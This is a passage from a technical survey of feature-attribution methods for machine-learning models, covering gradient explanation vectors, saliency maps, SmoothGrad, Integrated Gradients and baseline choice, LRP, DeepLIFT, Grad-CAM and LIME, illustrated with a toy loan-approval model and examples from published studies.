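The most demanding experiment, from drug discovery, predicted whether a compound is *mutagenic*, meaning that it causes mutations in DNA. Chemists check this with the Ames laboratory test. The dataset had Ames results for 6,512 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures. A Gaussian process classifier trained on 2,000 of them reached an area under the curve of 84% on the other 4,512, which means it scored a randomly chosen mutagenic compound higher than a randomly chosen non-mutagenic one 84% of the time. The findings held on ten further random splits of the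 data.

Chemists already knew that some substructures, called *toxicophores*, tend to make a compound mutagenic and that others, called *detoxicophores*, counteract them. The researchers had not given the model this knowledge, but nine of the ten toxicophores they examined had mostly positive gradients, and all five detoxicophores had mostly negative ones. When they ranked all 142 features by average gradient, nine toxicophores came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The exception, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st, and very few compounds in the data contained it. The detoxicophores had a mean rank of 138, close to the lowest possible mean of 140.

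Baehrens and colleagues conclude that their method could have discovered these substructures. This is convincing for the detoxicophores, but the case for the toxicophores is weaker. If the nine toxicophores had taken the top nine places, their mean rank would have been 5. Their actual mean rank was higher, so other substructures must have ranked among them, and a chemist without prior knowledge would have had to work out which ones cause mutations.

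This ranking is also a global score, since it averages gradients over the whole test set. Steroids, a family of compounds that includes many hormones, showed the need for local vectors. Nearly all the other compounds that contained the toxicophore epoxide had positive gradients for it, but in steroids almost all of these gradients were just below zero. Chemists had reported in the 1980s that epoxide does not make steroids mutagenic, so the model had learned a real exception that the average would have hidden. Another toxicophore, aliphatic nitrosamine, also seemed to have a weaker effect in steroids. Baehrens and colleagues knew of no earlier report of this, so it is a hypothesis for chemists to test.

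### From explanation vectors to saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the gradient to large image classifiers and credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique. Their neural network, trained on 1.2 million photographs, recognised 1,000 classes. For a given photograph and class, they took the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel's three colour values. For each pixel, they kept the largest absolute value among its three derivatives. The resulting *saliency map* is bright where a small change to a pixel would change the score most. A single backward pass gives all the derivatives, so a map takes very little computation.

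To test whether the maps showed where objects were, Simonyan and colleagues entered them in a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs. They combined each map with a method for separating regions by colour, because a map may highlight only an object's most distinctive part. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but their network had been trained without any examples of object locations. The result shows that the maps contain information about where an object is, but not why the network chose the class.

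A saliency map uses the gradient of a class's score, while an explanation vector uses the gradient of its probability. The network gives each class c a score S_c and converts the scores to probabilities by the *softmax* formula, P_c = exp(S_c)/Σ exp(S_j). Adding the same function of the image to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can change the gradient of S_c arbitrarily. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses this fact to question how reliable score gradients are. Explanation vectors do not have this problem because they depend only on the probabilities.

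A drawback of using the probability is that its gradient almost vanishes when the model is confident. Suppose A had savings of 10 instead of 1. The gradient of the loan score would be (0, 1, 10), but the approval probability would be about 0.9999, and the explanation vector would be roughly (0, 0.0001, 0.0007).

### When the gradient is zero

A's income has an entry of 0 because of saturation, even though A would have been refused with no income at all.

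Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found that saturation of this kind is widespread in a real image network. They took 30 random photographs and gradually brightened each from black to normal. The probability of the top class levelled off before full brightness for every photograph, and at about 20% of full brightness for most. The scores before the softmax levelled off too, so the softmax was not the only cause. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that gradients for important features flatten once the network has learned those features well, in which case better training would not solve the problem.

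They also tested one misleading map. The network recognised a photograph of a reflex camera with a probability of 0.994, but most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose to 0.997, so those pixels had not supported the decision. This led them to develop integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a baseline.

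Saturation can hide the importance of several features at once. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) gives an example in which the gradients for two inputs are both zero whenever the inputs sum to more than 1. If both inputs equal 1, the gradient assigns neither any importance, even though removing both would change the output.

Baehrens and colleagues discuss another way the vector can be zero. Suppose three clusters of points lie in a row, with the middle cluster in one class and the outer two in the other. The probability of the predicted class peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so its slope there is zero in every direction. For such cases they recommend the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the slopes change. If the probability of the other class is 1 − exp(−x1²), for example, the second derivative at the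 centre is 2 for x1 and 0 for x2, so x1 is the relevant feature. The Hessian does not show whether to increase or decrease x1, because moving either way leads to the other class.

The Hessian does not help with A's income, because second derivatives are also zero in a flat region. Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest a wider Parzen window, which can pick up differences further away. This works only for inputs not too far from a boundary.

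### Yes-or-no features, units and distant inputs

A derivative describes a tiny change, which has no real meaning for a payment record that is either clean or not. For A, the entry of 0.235 happens to be close to the true effect of losing the clean record, which lowers the probability from 0.62 to 0.38. For the version of A with savings of 10, the entry is only 0.0007, but losing the clean record would lower the probability from 0.9999 to 0.38. The same objection applies to the Ames experiment, because a chemist can add only whole epoxides to a molecule.

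Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, argue for replacing derivatives with the actual change in the prediction, f(x + h) − f(x), for a chosen step h. This handles yes-or-no features correctly. It also works for decision trees, which predict the same value throughout a leaf and so have a derivative of zero almost everywhere. However, someone has to choose the step, and the result depends on that choice. The probability would not change if A's income fell from 2 to 1, but it would drop by 0.12 if the income fell to 0.5. Larger steps are also more likely to create off-data inputs, and Scholbeck and colleagues advise shortening any step that makes the model extrapolate.

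The explanation vector also depends on the units of each feature. Suppose one unit of savings is $10,000. If the lender records savings in dollars instead, A's entry for savings falls from 0.235 to 0.0000235, while the entry for the payment record stays at 0.235. The model makes the same decisions, but savings now appear trivial. The direction of steepest increase changes too, because a dollar of savings and a whole clean record now count as steps of equal length.

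In the Iris and Ames experiments, Baehrens and colleagues rescaled every feature by its spread in the training data. This makes the entries of an explanation vector comparable but also dependent on the population. Moving a feature's zero point does not affect the gradient. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) reports identical gradient maps for equivalent networks given the same digits on scales of 0 to 1 and −1 to 0.

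Multiplying each entry by the feature's value removes the dependence on units but introduces a dependence on the zero point. B's vector is (0, 0, 0.235) and B's payment record is 0, so every product is zero, including the one for the feature that prevents B from getting the loan. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) describe the same problem for images in *SmoothGrad*. If black has the value 0, a map made this way can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

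Gradients have the same problem with collinear features, even though they describe only small steps. In the earlier example with two identical columns, the model that copies x1 has the gradient (1, 0) and the model that averages the columns has (0.5, 0.5), although their predictions agree on all real data.

Far from the training data, explanation vectors can point away from all the data, including positive examples. A Gaussian process classifier's probability returns to 0.5 there, whatever the class of the nearest examples. Where the classifier predicts the negative class, the probability of the positive class therefore rises as the input moves away from the data. Baehrens and colleagues reply that these vectors are too short to interfere with finding influential features. This holds as long as the vectors are not rescaled to the same length before plotting.

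### Noise and SmoothGrad

Gradients are also more sensitive than predictions to irregularities in the model. Baehrens and colleagues noticed that a single outlier in the training data could distort the vectors around it. They proposed replacing each vector with the average of the vectors in a small box around the input.

A similar idea became popular for images as SmoothGrad. Plain saliency maps usually look grainy, with bright pixels scattered across the picture. Smilkov and colleagues moved gradually from one photograph to a slightly altered copy that looked identical to a human. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. They therefore added random noise to the photograph, computed a map, repeated this with fresh noise, and averaged the maps:

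M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + εᵢ),

where M is the plain map and each εᵢ is a separate sample of normally distributed noise. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and more than about 50 samples made little visible difference. The averaged maps looked more coherent than plain ones in a random sample of 200 images. The researchers judged this by eye, since no correct map exists for comparison.

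Averaging changes what the map measures, and the noise level determines how far from A the method samples. If A's income varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average entry for income is still essentially zero. With a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the samples fall below the required income, and the entry rises to about 0.04.

Sarpong and Commey point out that it also matters whether the gradients keep their signs when they are averaged. The average of the signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model, but the average of their absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model. The smoothed model's output at x is the original model's average output over noisy copies of x. For example, if half the samples have a slope of 1 and half have a slope of −1, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 1.

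It remains uncertain whether smoothing removes noise or real information. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the grain reflects the network's reliance on fine detail. They attribute this to ReLU, a function used throughout most image networks. ReLU returns 0 for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so it has a sharp corner at zero. They scored each map by how much fine detail it contained. In a small network with ReLU, plain maps scored 0.390 and SmoothGrad maps 0.286. When they rounded off the corner and retrained the network, plain maps scored 0.202, and SmoothGrad barely changed them. In ResNet-50, a larger standard network, SmoothGrad lowered the score only from 0.263 to 0.247.

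Mehrpanah and colleagues count any departure from the plain gradient as a loss of faithfulness, so the plain gradient is perfectly faithful by definition, even when it gives A's income a score of zero. Their experiment is still good evidence that much of the grain comes from the network and that changing the network can remove it.

Gradient maps are still common. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) extends the approach to the tokens, or pieces of text, that language models read. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that training image classifiers on images altered to fool them made their maps sparser and less sensitive to small changes in the input. However, the maps could then change even when the prediction stayed the same and the scores barely changed. Adding a smoothing filter inside the network reduced this side effect.

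## Contributions measured from a baseline

The feature that would change an output most is often not the one that contributed most to it. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times investment 1 plus 10 times investment 2. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so any extra money should go into investment 2. But a person who put $100,000 into investment 1 and $1,000 into investment 2 would end up with $115,000, and $105,000 of that would come from investment 1.

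Multiplying each slope by the amount invested gives the contributions here because the model is linear and the comparison is with investing nothing. The loan model is not linear. The most direct way to measure contributions to its score is to remove one feature at a time, by replacing its value with the baseline value, and record how far the score falls. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0, 0), an applicant with no income, no savings and no clean payment record, whose score f is 0. Applicant A has the values (2, 1, 1) and a score of 2. Setting any one of A's three values to 0 lowers the score to 1.

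Removal therefore gives A the contributions (1, 1, 1), which add up to 3, although A's score is only 2 higher than the baseline's. Savings and payment record together add one point, and this point is counted once for each of them because removing either one loses the whole point.

Features that can replace each other cause the opposite error. In the earlier example, two inputs both equal 1 and the model's output levels off once their sum reaches 1. Removing either input alone doesn't change the output, so both get a contribution of 0. Something similar happens in images, where neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the resulting map focused on the main subject only if the squares were large.

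No list with one number per feature can avoid such errors entirely. Removing A's savings lowers the score by one point, as does removing the payment record or removing both. Contributions of one point each would match the single removals but would add up to two points for the joint removal. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare can match every possible removal only if the model behaves linearly.

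### Completeness and Integrated Gradients

Most contribution methods give up on matching single removals and match the removal of everything at once. This requirement is called *completeness*: the contributions φᵢ must add up to the output for the input x minus the output for the baseline x′,

Σ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan set out *Integrated Gradients* in full in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their method turns the baseline into the input gradually, moving all the features together in a straight line. Over each tiny step, the output changes by the sum of every feature's slope times the distance that feature moved. The method credits each feature with its own term in that sum and adds up the credits over the whole path:

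IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Here α is the fraction of the path covered so far, and the integral is the feature's average slope along the path. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the credits for all the small steps add up to the total change.

On the path from (0, 0, 0) to A, the values at α are (2α, α, α). The slope for income is 1 until income reaches the required amount, halfway along the path, and 0 after that. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying this by the income difference of 2 gives a contribution of 1. The slope for savings equals the payment record, which rises steadily from 0 to 1, so it averages 0.5. The slope for the payment record also averages 0.5. A's contributions are therefore (1, 0.5, 0.5), which add up to 2.

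This repairs the zero that income got from the plain gradient. It also divides the point that savings and payment record earn together.

These numbers are contributions to the score f. Applying the same method to the approval probability gives about (0.20, 0.12, 0.12), which adds up to the rise from 0.18 to 0.62. Income's share drops from 50% to 46% because the probability curve is flatter near the start of the path, where income has its effect.

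A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. With ten points, the sum in the original paper gives A's savings a contribution of 0.55 instead of 0.5. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise checking this every time. In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested a related method on bird photographs. Its contributions missed the correct total by 19% on average with 10 steps and by 1.3% with 200.

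Contributions can add up to the correct total without being sensible individually. Multiplying A's gradient by A's feature values gives (0, 1, 1), which also adds up to 2. The point missing from income happens to cancel the point counted twice for savings and payment record.

Single-feature removal is still useful. Ancona and colleagues compared it with Integrated Gradients on an image of a handwritten zero. Only Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit. When they deleted pixels in the order each method ranked them, the output changed faster with removal's ranking for about the first 20 pixels, and faster with the Integrated Gradients ranking after that. They concluded that removal better describes each pixel in isolation, while Integrated Gradients better captures the effect of many pixels together.

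### Which baseline, and who chooses it

A different baseline, (0, 1, 0), represents an applicant with A's savings but no income or clean record. The baseline score is still 0, so there are still two points to divide, but Integrated Gradients now gives (1, 0, 1). Savings get nothing because they do not change along the path. The payment record gets a full point because savings are already at A's level when the record starts to improve.

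Both answers are valid because they explain what raises A's score above that of two different people: (0, 0, 0) is a person with nothing, and (0, 1, 0) is a person with the same savings as A and nothing else. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline with an output near zero that also conveys "a complete absence of signal". Both baselines meet the first condition, since each has a score of zero. The second condition doesn't clearly favour (0, 0, 0), because having zero savings is itself unfavourable information about an applicant. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) stress in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that every baseline carries an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing.

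In practice, whoever runs the software chooses the baseline, and many programs use zeros by default. This choice can change the contributions without changing the model or its decisions. A feature whose value equals the baseline always gets a contribution of zero, so a lender who wanted savings to look irrelevant could use each applicant's own savings as the baseline.

A baseline that suits an approval may also be useless for explaining a refusal. Applicant B's contributions measured from (0, 0, 0) are (1, 0, 0). These account for B's score of 1, but B presumably wants to know why the score is not higher. B's contributions measured from A are (0, 0, −1), so the payment record accounts for the whole difference between the two applicants.

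The usual baseline for images is a black picture. Because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a black pixel gets a score of zero even if the network relies on it, just as it does when the gradient is multiplied by the pixel's value. With a white baseline, white pixels get zero instead. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average picture. However, a blurred baseline gives zero to pixels inside a large, evenly coloured object, because blurring doesn't change them.

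*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared baselines on 500 photographs using a standard image network. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. Scores are higher when a map's top-ranked pixels have the largest effect when added or deleted. But such tests also depend on what replaces a deleted pixel, so they cannot show which baseline is right.

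An average baseline may describe something that cannot exist. If 70% of applicants have clean records, the average payment record is 0.7, which no applicant has. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which tests explanation methods on a simplified model of the atmosphere, raises the same concern about average states that never occur. It also points out that having to name a baseline is useful because it makes the question explicit.

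Other methods use many baselines. *Expected Gradients*, one of several that *FRInGe* (2026) reviews, averages the results of Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from a dataset. If half the draws were (0, 0, 0) and half were (0, 1, 0), A's contributions would be (1, 0.25, 0.75). Averaging makes the result less dependent on any single baseline, but someone still has to choose the dataset. A lender would get different contributions by drawing from all past applicants than from only approved ones.

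*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) studies models that detect depression from brain recordings. It runs Integrated Gradients with two baselines, a flat signal and random noise with the same mean and variance as the training recordings, and compares the results. This seems more informative than averaging them, because a reader can see which contributions depend on the baseline.

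### The path and the axioms

The route from the baseline to the input matters as well. Starting from (0, 0, 0), suppose savings rise to 1 before the payment record moves. Savings have no effect while the record is 0, so they get nothing and the record gets the full point. If the record moves first, savings get the point. Every route satisfies completeness, because the total depends only on where the path starts and ends. (Averaging over all the orders in which features can change gives the Shapley value.)

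The straight line is the simplest route, but it can pass through inputs unlike the data. The midpoint between (0, 0, 0) and A, for example, is an applicant with half a clean record. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) use the model's gradients to choose the route, changing the least important pixels first. In their example, this leaves less noise outside the object that the network recognised. However, features with identical roles may no longer get equal contributions.

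Sundararajan, Taly and Yan defended the straight line with *axioms*, properties that they thought any good method should have. Completeness is one of them. The others are:

- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero contribution. A's income shows that the plain gradient fails this test.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
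- *Linearity*: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its contributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same contributions.
- *Symmetry*: two features get equal contributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argued that only path methods satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance together, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Both claims were too strong. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found counterexamples to the first. The second fails because the symmetry axiom restricts the path only when two features have the same baseline value and the same input value. A method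 could therefore preserve symmetry by following a straight line in those cases and a different path in all others.

In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repaired the argument by adding axioms. One requires contributions to stay the same when a feature's units change, as long as the baseline is converted too. Integrated Gradients satisfies this axiom, unlike explanation vectors, because a change of units scales the slope and the difference from the baseline by reciprocal factors, which cancel when the two are multiplied. Among paths on which no feature reverses direction, only the straight line satisfies both this axiom and symmetry.

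Another of their results concerns how to divide credit for a product. Integrated Gradients divides it in proportion to the exponents, so if the loan model used x2²·x3, A's savings would get 2/3 of a point and the payment record 1/3. The Shapley value would still give each half a point. Whether squaring a feature should earn it more credit is a matter of judgement, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that one method is best for every purpose.

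Zhang and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a set of axioms much like these determines how credit is divided once the path is fixed. To choose the path and its starting point, they train a second model that gradually turns random noise into realistic images, and they trace each photograph back to its own starting point. On a set of small images, they compare this curved path with a straight line between the same two endpoints. Neither is clearly better, which suggests that in this case the starting point matters more than the path's shape. They do not claim that their choice of path is always best.

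The axioms can also be harder to satisfy when a method accounts for how features influence each other. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) sends contributions along a causal graph that the user supplies. It fails one of the standard axioms and guarantees some others only if the graph meets extra conditions.

These axioms restrict how a method divides the difference from a baseline, but the user still has to choose the baseline. None of the axioms gives a reason to choose (0, 0, 0) over (0, 1, 0).

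### Passing a quantity back through the network

Integrated Gradients needs many gradient calculations for one explanation. Several other methods need only one backward pass. They start from the output and divide a quantity among the units of each earlier layer until they reach the features.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the classifier's output, which is called relevance. It divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each one contributed to its input. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 2 and two units contributed 3 and −1 to its input, they receive relevances of 3 and −1, which add up to 2. If the contributions were 3 and −2.99, they would receive 600 and −598, because each contribution is divided by their sum, 0.01. A common version, the ε rule, adds a small number to this denominator to prevent such extreme values.

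LRP is designed to conserve the total relevance from layer to layer, so that the features' contributions add up to f(x), but constants inside the network can absorb some of it. Ancona and colleagues prove that in networks whose only nonlinear function is ReLU, the ε rule gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input. LRP then has the same problem with saturation. For example, a network could compute the income term of the loan model as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1). For A, the ReLU outputs 0, so the constant absorbs all the relevance and income gets none.

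*DeepLIFT* solves this by running the baseline through the network too. Its contributions add up to the difference between the two outputs. At each nonlinear unit, it replaces the gradient with the unit's change in output divided by its change in input. Between the baseline and A, the input of the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so this ratio is 0.5. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so income contributes 0.5 times the income difference of 2, which is 1. With a zero baseline, no constants and only ReLUs, DeepLIFT also reduces to gradient times input.

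DeepLIFT agreed closely with Integrated Gradients in most of the tests by Ancona and colleagues, but not in networks that multiply features together. The version they analysed uses the ordinary gradient for products, so it would give A's savings and payment record a full point each, double counting just as single-feature removal does.

DeepLIFT also breaks implementation invariance, as *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* points out. The networks ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)) give identical outputs for every input. For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the attributions (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, while DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. This example contradicts one of Sarpong and Commey's comparisons, which lists DeepLIFT's standard rule as implementation-invariant.

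*Grad-CAM* traces the class score back to a late layer of an image network, not all the way to the pixels. That layer contains feature maps, coarse grids that record where in the image the network detected some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each map, multiplies the map by that average, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

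Grad-CAM is gradient times input applied to the feature maps, except that it averages the gradient over each map. If the network averages each map and takes a weighted sum of the averages, the gradient is the same everywhere on a map, so averaging it loses nothing. The values in the grid then add up to the class score minus a constant, before Grad-CAM sets the negative ones to zero. In other networks, the values do not generally add up this way, and Grad-CAM can miss relevant places. For example, if a map has values of 3 and 1 at two positions, with gradients of 1 and −1, the average gradient is 0 and Grad-CAM shows nothing at either position. HiResCAM, a variant that skips the averaging, gives 3 and −1.

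### Five hidden choices

Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between such methods to five choices that researchers often leave unstated. The loan model shows how each one can change a result for A:

| Choice | Question | Effect for A |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Compared with what? | Savings get 0.5 from (0, 0, 0) and 0 from (0, 1, 0) |
| Path | By what route? | Savings get 0.5 on a straight line, 0 if they change before the record and 1 if they change after it |
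| Conservation rule | What total does the method pass back, and how does it divide it? | Income gets 0 from LRP and 1 from DeepLIFT |
| Value function | What is the output when a feature is absent? | Removing the record costs 1 point if "absent" means 0, but 0.3 if it means the average over applicants of whom 70% have clean records |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs does the method try? | Income matters only if the method tries cuts of more than 1 |

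Single-feature removal depends on the reference and the value function, and Integrated Gradients depends on the reference and the path. LRP and DeepLIFT depend mainly on their conservation rules, although DeepLIFT also needs a reference. The perturbation distribution matters most for methods that sample many altered inputs, such as LIME.

Sarpong and Commey argue that we can learn about the model from a disagreement between two methods only if the methods share these choices. Removal gives A's savings a score of 1 and Integrated Gradients gives them 0.5, but an engineer would learn nothing about the loan model from that gap. If two runs of the same method with the same settings disagreed, the cause would be instability in the method, for example from using too few samples.

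Factors outside the five choices can also change a contribution. Explaining the probability instead of the score changed income's share for A, and contributions for single pixels are not comparable with those for whole regions. Sarpong and Commey include both the output being explained and the definition of a feature in a separate checklist of ten things to report with any set of contributions.

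## Local surrogate models: LIME

A *surrogate model* is a simple model that imitates an opaque one. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, builds a small linear surrogate that imitates a classifier around a single input, and uses its coefficients as feature scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, which has six steps:

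1. Divide the input into components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the *superpixels* of an image, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make N altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of components switched off.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
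5. Select up to K components and fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which of them are on.
6. Report the coefficients.

The components of a LIME explanation can differ from the classifier's own features. For example, a text classifier may receive long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a person, while its LIME explanation consists of weights on words.

In symbols, the explanation of an input x is

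ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), minimised over all g in G, where

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f is the output being explained, usually a class probability, and G is the family of permitted surrogates, in this case linear models. The *mask* z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which components are on, and z is the altered copy it produces. L is the sum of the surrogate's squared errors over all the copies, each multiplied by the copy's weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ, the *kernel width*, sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. The complexity penalty Ω(g) is zero if g has at most K nonzero coefficients and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K components exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues select them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then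 refit the model.

On a 2016 laptop, LIME took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 perturbed copies of the input. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

### A surrogate for applicant A

The loan model has only three features, so there are eight possible masks and no need for random sampling. Suppose that "off" means zero, that all eight copies have equal weight, and that the surrogate may use all three features. The best linear fit to the score f is

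g = −0.25 + 1·z1 + 0.5·z2 + 0.5·z3,

where z1, z2 and z3 are 1 if A's income, savings and record are on.

| Income | Savings | Record | Model's score f | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 0 | −0.25 |
| off | off | on | 0 | 0.25 |
| off | on | off | 0 | 0.25 |
| off | on | on | 1 | 0.75 |
| on | off | off | 1 | 0.75 |
| on | off | on | 1 | 1.25 |
| on | on | off | 1 | 1.25 |
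| on | on | on | 2 | 1.75 |

Each coefficient is the average score with the feature on minus the average with it off. For savings, this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) derives a similar rule for superpixels. When the kernel is wide, a superpixel's coefficient is proportional to the difference between the average output with that superpixel on and the average output over all copies.

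The last row is A, unaltered. The surrogate predicts 1.75 and the model gives 2. The gap comes entirely from the interaction between savings and payment record, because a linear model must give each a fixed amount whether or not the other is present. The best linear fit gives each half a point, which leaves an error of 0.25 for every mask.

A reader who sees only the coefficients (1, 0.5, 0.5) cannot detect any of this, because a model that added half a point for savings and half a point for a clean record would have the same coefficients. In that model, unlike the real one, an applicant with a bad record would still benefit from savings. A reader who also had the intercept and the model's true score could tell from the gap between the surrogate's score and the true score that some of the features interact, but not which ones.

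In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro and colleagues use LIME to explain why a neural network rated the sentence "This is not bad" as positive. LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", although only the combination was responsible. A reader could easily conclude that "bad" by itself makes the network's rating more positive.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the surrogate fits and showing the user that estimate. This would help, but a good overall fit can still hide an important interaction. A's surrogate explains 86% of the variation in the score across the eight masks.

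### Components and their absence

Someone has to choose the components before LIME can run, and this choice limits what the explanation can show. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no selection of superpixels can explain the decision, because the tone covers the whole picture.

The choice of components can also hide a flaw in the model. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) studied a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and budgets. Earlier work had found that networks trained on the same dataset often rely on identification codes printed on the pages, a shortcut that would fail on other documents. Telnoff and colleagues explained 60 predictions using boxes around each piece of text as components, and the code was the most important component in 15 of them. With SLIC, a standard superpixel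 algorithm, the code was among the top five components in only 5 of those 15 documents. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39, probably because the superpixels merged the small code with the background. The comparison somewhat favours text boxes because it includes only documents where they ranked the code first, but an engineer using SLIC would probably have missed the shortcut in most of those documents.

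LIME also requires a definition of "off" for each kind of feature. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) report in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of the method and its variants, that LIME typically turns off a superpixel by replacing it with a reference colour, and a word by deleting it or replacing it with a placeholder. Many of the resulting copies are off-data inputs.

For tables, the standard software divides each numeric feature into ranges, by default four with a quarter of the training examples in each. A feature is on if its value falls in the same range as the original value, and off otherwise. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) points out that the explanation is then about the range, such as "feature 3 being between 1.5 and 7.8". If nearly all the lender's past applicants earned at least the required amount, switching A's income off would usually replace it with another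 sufficient income, so its coefficient would be close to 0 instead of 1.

### The width of the neighbourhood

The equal weights in A's example correspond to an extremely wide kernel. If D² is the number of features that are off and σ is 1, the coefficients become (1, 0.73, 0.73), and the surrogate predicts 1.93 for A. As σ shrinks further, copies with several features off lose almost all influence, so the coefficients approach (1, 1, 1), the contributions from removing one feature at a time. The coefficient for savings can therefore range from half a point to a whole point, depending on the value of σ, which the reader may never see.

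When there are many components, a very narrow kernel can give copies almost no weight. If an image has 100 superpixels and σ = 1, a typical random copy has about 50 superpixels off and a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²². *GLIME* (2023) shows that this can happen to most of LIME's copies. The software's penalty on large coefficients then outweighs the data. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) explained a random forest that classifies wines and found that every coefficient was zero at a kernel width of 0.1. They note that the software for tabular data sets the width to 0.75 "with no further explanation".

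Intermediate widths can fail too. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, tested LIME on the model f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight irrelevant features added. With a width of 1, LIME correctly gave the irrelevant features coefficients near zero, but it gave x₁ and x₂ coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although their effects are equally large. With a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ dropped to zero while that of x₁ did not.

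A feature that the model uses can disappear from the explanation because LIME divides each feature's values into ranges. A feature's coefficient depends on the difference between the weighted average output inside the range containing the input's value and the average outside it. If there are values both above and below that range, their outputs can average the same as those inside, which makes the coefficient zero. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that for linear models each coefficient is proportional to the true slope, but the factor differs between features and can be zero. They advise against reading much into the sizes of the coefficients. They also prove that the surrogate's prediction is generally wrong at the input it explains, even when the model is linear.

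### Different answers from the same input

Because LIME chooses its copies at random, two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise", but later measurements suggest it is much less robust.

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a forest of 500 trees to classify breast tumours from 30 features. They used LIME to explain one prediction 100 times, with 1,000 copies per run and five features per explanation. Only three features appeared every time. Explanations were less stable for a neural network that predicts sepsis in intensive care from 25 measurements at each of 24 time points, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. They measured the overlap between two explanations by dividing the number of features they share by the number that appear in either. For two patients, the overlap averaged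 between 0.17 and 0.37, depending on the patient and on how many top features they counted. Two lists of five that share two features have an overlap of 0.25, so a doctor who ran LIME twice could get two mostly different explanations.
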